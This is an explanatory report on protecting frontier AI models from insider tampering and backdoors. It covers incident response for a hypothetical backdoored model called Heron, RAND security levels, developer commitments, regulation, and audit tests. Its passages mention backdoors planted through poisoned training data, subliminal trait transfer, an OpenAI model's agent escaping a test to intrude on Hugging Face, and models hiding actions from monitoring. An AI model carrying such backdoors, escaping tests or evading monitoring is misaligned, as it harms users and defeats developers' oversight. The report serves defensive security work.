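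Reading the training data is much less useful, because if the two models share a base model, subliminal learning could pass on a hidden trait through text that looks harmless. So the developer should discard everything Heron wrote for Heron 2, whether or not it looks suspicious. If the data labels and the training log show that Heron 2 first trained on this material on day 20 of its run, the developer goes back to the checkpoint from day 19. Without labels, the developer would have to discard all synthetic data from those 90 days.

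Heron may have influenced its successor, Heron 2, without writing anything for it. If Heron scored Heron 2's attempts during reinforcement learning, the developer has to repeat that stage with another grader. If Heron filtered the pretraining data, the developer should screen the original data again with a trusted filter and examine every document on which the two filters disagree. If Heron let any poisoned data through, the developer might have to restart Heron 2's pretraining from the beginning.

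### Withdrawing the model or restricting it

During the inquiry, the developer has to decide whether anyone may keep using Heron. Withdrawing it immediately is safer for users because nobody can block a trigger they don't know about. Microsoft also warns that an AI system can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first.

But the alarm may be false, and withdrawing Heron could disrupt any important services customers have built on it. Withdrawal can also warn the attacker, whereas keeping the model available and monitoring it closely might reveal who is sending the trigger. NIST tells responders to weigh quick recovery against the value of observing an attacker. It also says they should consult their lawyers before letting an attack continue, because the attacker may use the time to break into other systems.

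The decision is much easier if the developer has an older approved version of Heron from before the earliest possible tampering. The developer can switch customers to it within minutes and keep the suspect version on an isolated machine for testing. Switching means losing the chance to catch someone using the trigger, but the developer shouldn't put customers at risk without their knowledge to keep that chance.

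Restricted service is reasonable if the evidence is weak and no older version is available. Heron could keep answering questions, but without tools or access to customers' files. After a set period, perhaps three days, Heron should go offline unless two people from outside the product team agree to extend the restricted service. Inside the company, staff should cut off Heron's access to code and training data on the first day, because each further day of its work would add more to check.

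The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July 2026, would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

### Whom to tell, and when

In the first hours, only the responders, the lawyers and a few senior people need to know. They should communicate outside the company's usual chat system, which the attacker may be reading. If an executive is a possible suspect, the responders should report to the board. NIST recommends telling human resources about malicious insiders and deciding in advance who may contact the police.

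A developer should notify customers as soon as they can do something to protect themselves, even if the cause is still unclear. A company that lets Heron write software might want to stop its agents, replace the credentials they could read and review their recent code. The first notice will probably be incomplete. According to Willison, Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July by an AI agent whose model it couldn't identify, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. By the end of the month, OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). A developer should therefore say which facts it has confirmed and when it will publish the next update.

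Whether a developer must tell regulators depends on the place and the product. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and that other EU rules may apply when an incident disrupts essential or financial services. The US bill would require reports only for a short list of events, such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a model hiding its actions from monitoring. A backdoor that the developer found before anyone used it might not qualify. The developer should consider reporting it anyway, since a government may know of similar attacks elsewhere.

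Other AI developers may have hired the same contractor or installed the same package. They need the hashes of the poisoned files and the names of the affected suppliers quickly so they can search their own systems. The backdoor's trigger should stay within a small group until the tampered model is offline everywhere, because anyone who learns the trigger could use it.

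## Judging a developer's controls from outside

Customers and governments can't see most of these controls. Heron's developer may state that two people approve every release, but an outsider has to decide how far to trust that statement. To do so, the outsider needs a scale to measure the developer against and evidence not selected by the developer.

### RAND's five Security Levels

The best-known scale, from the American research organisation RAND (2024), grades a system by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. RAND interviewed security specialists from AI companies, government and the wider industry.

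| Level | Attackers it should stop | Does it cover insiders? |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | No |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | No |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Yes |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Yes, with occasional integrity tests of employees |
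| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Yes, with supervised access for everyone |

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A company could reach that level and still have no defence against someone like the ByteDance intern. At SL3, RAND groups disgruntled employees with criminal hackers because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ.

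RAND designed the levels to prevent the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and did not cover the integrity of models. Many of the measures still help against tampering, because a thief and a saboteur often need the same access.

| RAND's measure | First required at | Value against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-party authorisation for sensitive access to weights | SL3 | High, if it covers changing the weights as well as reading them |
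| Frequent comparison of systems with an approved configuration | SL3 | Finds altered software, but not altered weights in a live run |
| Insider-threat programme, and red-team tests of insider attacks | SL3 | High |
| SLSA Level 3 for all software | SL4 | Makes tampering during a build harder |
| Hardware protection for monitoring logs | SL4 | Makes it harder to hide a change |
| Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store | SL4 | Almost none |

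The last measure works against theft because a thief has to move terabytes out, but it may not stop a saboteur, who might need to send in only a small change.

RAND's lists of measures don't include screening training data for poison, replaying parts of a run, or tying test results to the exact weights that the developer releases. A developer could in principle meet every requirement of SL4 and still train Heron on 250 poisoned documents. Nevo, who led the RAND research, takes a broader view in a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national programme to protect AI from malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. The essay recommends that no insider acting alone should be able to modify the weights.

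RAND warns that its security levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. But some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND adds that extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another. An assessor who hears that a company is "at SL3" should therefore ask which measures it has, and whether they protect anything besides the confidentiality of the weights.

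### The unfinished SL5 standard

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, aims to make it achievable. The task force is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, and its core team wrote the draft by Thiergart and colleagues that earlier sections have drawn on. Security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre companies contributed. The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, with a note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

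The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, therefore focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. It omits most of the ordinary controls that SL5 would need, which later versions will map from existing government standards. Its building requirements depend on whether the developer is guarding against theft alone or also against sabotage.

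An assessor can draw questions from the draft, but can't certify a developer against it. The finished standard may also come too late for its main purpose. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

### What developers have promised and what they have shown

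A developer's document may contain a binding commitment, a goal, advice to others, or a report of something already working. These kinds of statement are easy to confuse, and Anthropic's documents contain several of them.

| Statement by Anthropic | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|
| Multi-party authorisation for access to weights, mandatory code review, package provenance and insider red-teaming (October 2024) | Non-binding plan, with many of the listed measures already in place |
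| Controls on insiders up to and including the chief executive (July 2026) | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour (due 1 January 2027) | Public goal |
| Signatures on all internal token traffic (October 2026) | Report of a working control |

The first row comes from the page that records changes to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The same page shows that Anthropic weakened its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

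The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes a much more demanding recommendation for the industry. Once AI can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even insiders with the most access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument must cover unauthorised changes to models. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, so an assessor shouldn't treat this one as a commitment.

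Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* contains the best evidence that a control is operating. Anthropic now signs the tokens that pass between its internal systems, and these signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless integrity fault, which shows that the control was running. Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether answers from its live service come from a specific set of weights, which could reveal that the weights had been swapped. Anthropic reported both of these itself, and the public roadmap leaves out some security details.

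The roadmap's dates are a concern because Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, months before its 1 July 2027 target for hardening its internal systems against theft and tampering. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of the planned improvements by then.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach its highest risk category, even if OpenAI never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on protecting companies' internal models, finds the details of those safeguards vague or missing. OpenAI's reports on the Axios and TanStack incidents provide more usable evidence because the company admits gaps in its package-age rules.

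In its 2025 framework, which Nevo reviewed, Google DeepMind planned to raise security to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 doesn't cover insiders. A written policy can also fail in practice, as xAI found when someone bypassed its review of changes to Grok's prompt.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies at roughly SL3 overall. If that is right, they should be able to stop a disgruntled employee from stealing model weights, but the public evidence is too limited to show that they could also stop that employee from changing the weights.

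### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US government's cost-cutting body DOGE, reported that it had broken into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026, in a test Anthropic hadn't arranged. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* says that Cathedral's human researchers failed for several days before its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in business software made by other companies, and reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia's summary of The Washington Post's account.

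Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and seen contact and account details for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral hadn't reached source code or weights. It also said that Anthropic's own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It kept the affected services offline until their suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws.

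The two companies disagree about how Cathedral behaved and how much the break-in matters. Anthropic pays outsiders who find security flaws, and it accuses Cathedral of breaking that programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did during the break-in. It also thinks Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both have something to gain, since Cathedral sells security services to the US government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

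Neither account describes a way to change a model. But personnel files and private messages could help an attacker choose which engineer to bribe or impersonate. The break-in also gave outsiders information that Anthropic's published plans hadn't, because it tested particular systems on a particular day. It provides no evidence about Anthropic's training cluster, which Cathedral didn't reach.

### Laws and voluntary commitments

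The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show they comply. To address insider threats, the code calls for background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights and for inspecting training data for signs of tampering.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. That wording fits tampering better than RAND's security levels do, but the law lets each developer choose its own controls. A developer has to report an unauthorised change to the weights only if it leads to death or injury, so that provision wouldn't require it to report a backdoor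 it found before it hurt anyone.

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies. Its security catalogue is the source of the dual-authorisation rule, but the Foundation for American Innovation found that neither the catalogue nor other common standards were designed for AI training. They lack even a shared vocabulary for events such as checkpoint manipulation. A developer can therefore receive a clean report from a SOC 2 audit, a common review of a company's security controls, without any auditor asking who can overwrite a checkpoint. NIST is writing a profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Its *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) shows that the profile still needed further drafting and consultation in the spring.

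The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each due to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no set date to finish.

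Hiring an auditor by December 31 will reveal little by itself, because the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). People in the audit business have asked for rules on who may do this work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the question of who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from such rules, but the worry is reasonable, since a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

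The accord's controls also focus on what models can do, such as helping with cyberattacks or entering systems they shouldn't. An auditor could confirm that all of these controls work and still not check whether a single engineer can alter the model.

### Auditors, embedded assessors and red teams

Self-reporting costs little, and the developer knows its own systems best. But the developer also decides what to publish and has good reasons to leave out weaknesses. One legitimate reason is that attackers read these reports too.

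Embedded assessors can see what the public version omits. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

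METR's review of part of an Anthropic risk report, also from October, shows the value of deeper access. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review covered models that misbehave on their own, not people who tamper with them, but a developer would need many of the same logs and alarms to catch both.

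This access has drawbacks. Six more people can now see sensitive systems, so they should be listed on the access map and given read-only access. Assessors who spend months beside a company's engineers may become reluctant to criticise them. They may also be experts in testing models but have never examined a build system. Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. Its policy now lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers, which is better than leaving the choice to management.

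A red team tests defences by attacking them with permission. RAND's SL3 calls for an elite outside team that can read the system's design and code and also tests insider attacks. Nevo proposes that US intelligence and military agencies attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, sometimes starting with an insider's credentials. A private team can't match a state's methods, but a developer may not want its own government's agents inside its training cluster.

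A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the team may have run out of time or missed the easiest route. Embedded assessors are better placed to judge routine work, such as whether reviewers read what they approve. It is probably best to let the assessors choose where the red team attacks, since they will have noticed which rules people ignore.

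### Evidence to ask for

An assessor with two weeks at Heron's developer should ask for evidence that would look different if the controls didn't work, and should choose the samples themselves.

The assessor first checks the developer's access map by watching an administrator export the current permissions from the live systems, then comparing the export with the map. An account that appears only in the export, like the one the Beijing engineer used, counts as a failure.

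The assessor should next check approvals, starting from a list of the changes that reached the training code, datasets and released weights, and asking for the approval behind each one. An assessor who started from the approval records would miss every change that nobody approved. If 2% of changes lacked a valid approval, a random sample of 60 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance.

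The assessor then tries to make an unauthorised change to a harmless test file through each path on the map, first with an ordinary researcher's credentials and later with an administrator's. Heron's first map had seven paths, and the two repairs described earlier closed four, so attempts through those four should fail. Attempts through the other three may succeed, but each should set off an alarm. Only a few senior people should know the date, because staff who know it will watch more closely than usual.

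To check a release, the assessor rebuilds Heron's serving program from source on machines that the developer's build team doesn't control, and converts the approved weights again. The hashes of both results should match those in the manifest that the live servers use.

Finally, after the developer has handed over the log's hashes, the assessor picks one segment of the training run at random and watches a replay. If a 100-day run is divided into 500 segments, replaying one would occupy the whole cluster for about five hours and cost roughly $90,000 at the prices assumed earlier. If an insider had altered a single segment, this test would have only a 0.2% chance of finding it. The test is still useful because a developer that has lost its data or never made its training deterministic can't pass.

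| Evidence | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access map | The developer knows which accounts can change the model | People may misuse the access they are meant to have |
| Sample of approvals | Changes rarely bypass the approval rule | Reviewers may approve without reading, or a thief may hold two people's credentials |
| Attempted unauthorised change | The systems enforce the rules, and staff notice attempts | An attacker may know a path that isn't on the map |
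| Rebuild of a release | The program and converted weights came from the stated inputs | The source code or the original weights may contain a backdoor |
| Replay of a training segment | The records are usable, and that segment ran as recorded | Other segments may differ, or the recorded data may contain poison |

If the developer allows only one of these tests, the assessor should choose the unauthorised change test, because it checks the map, the approval rule and the alarms at once, and the developer can't pass it by supplying documents alone.
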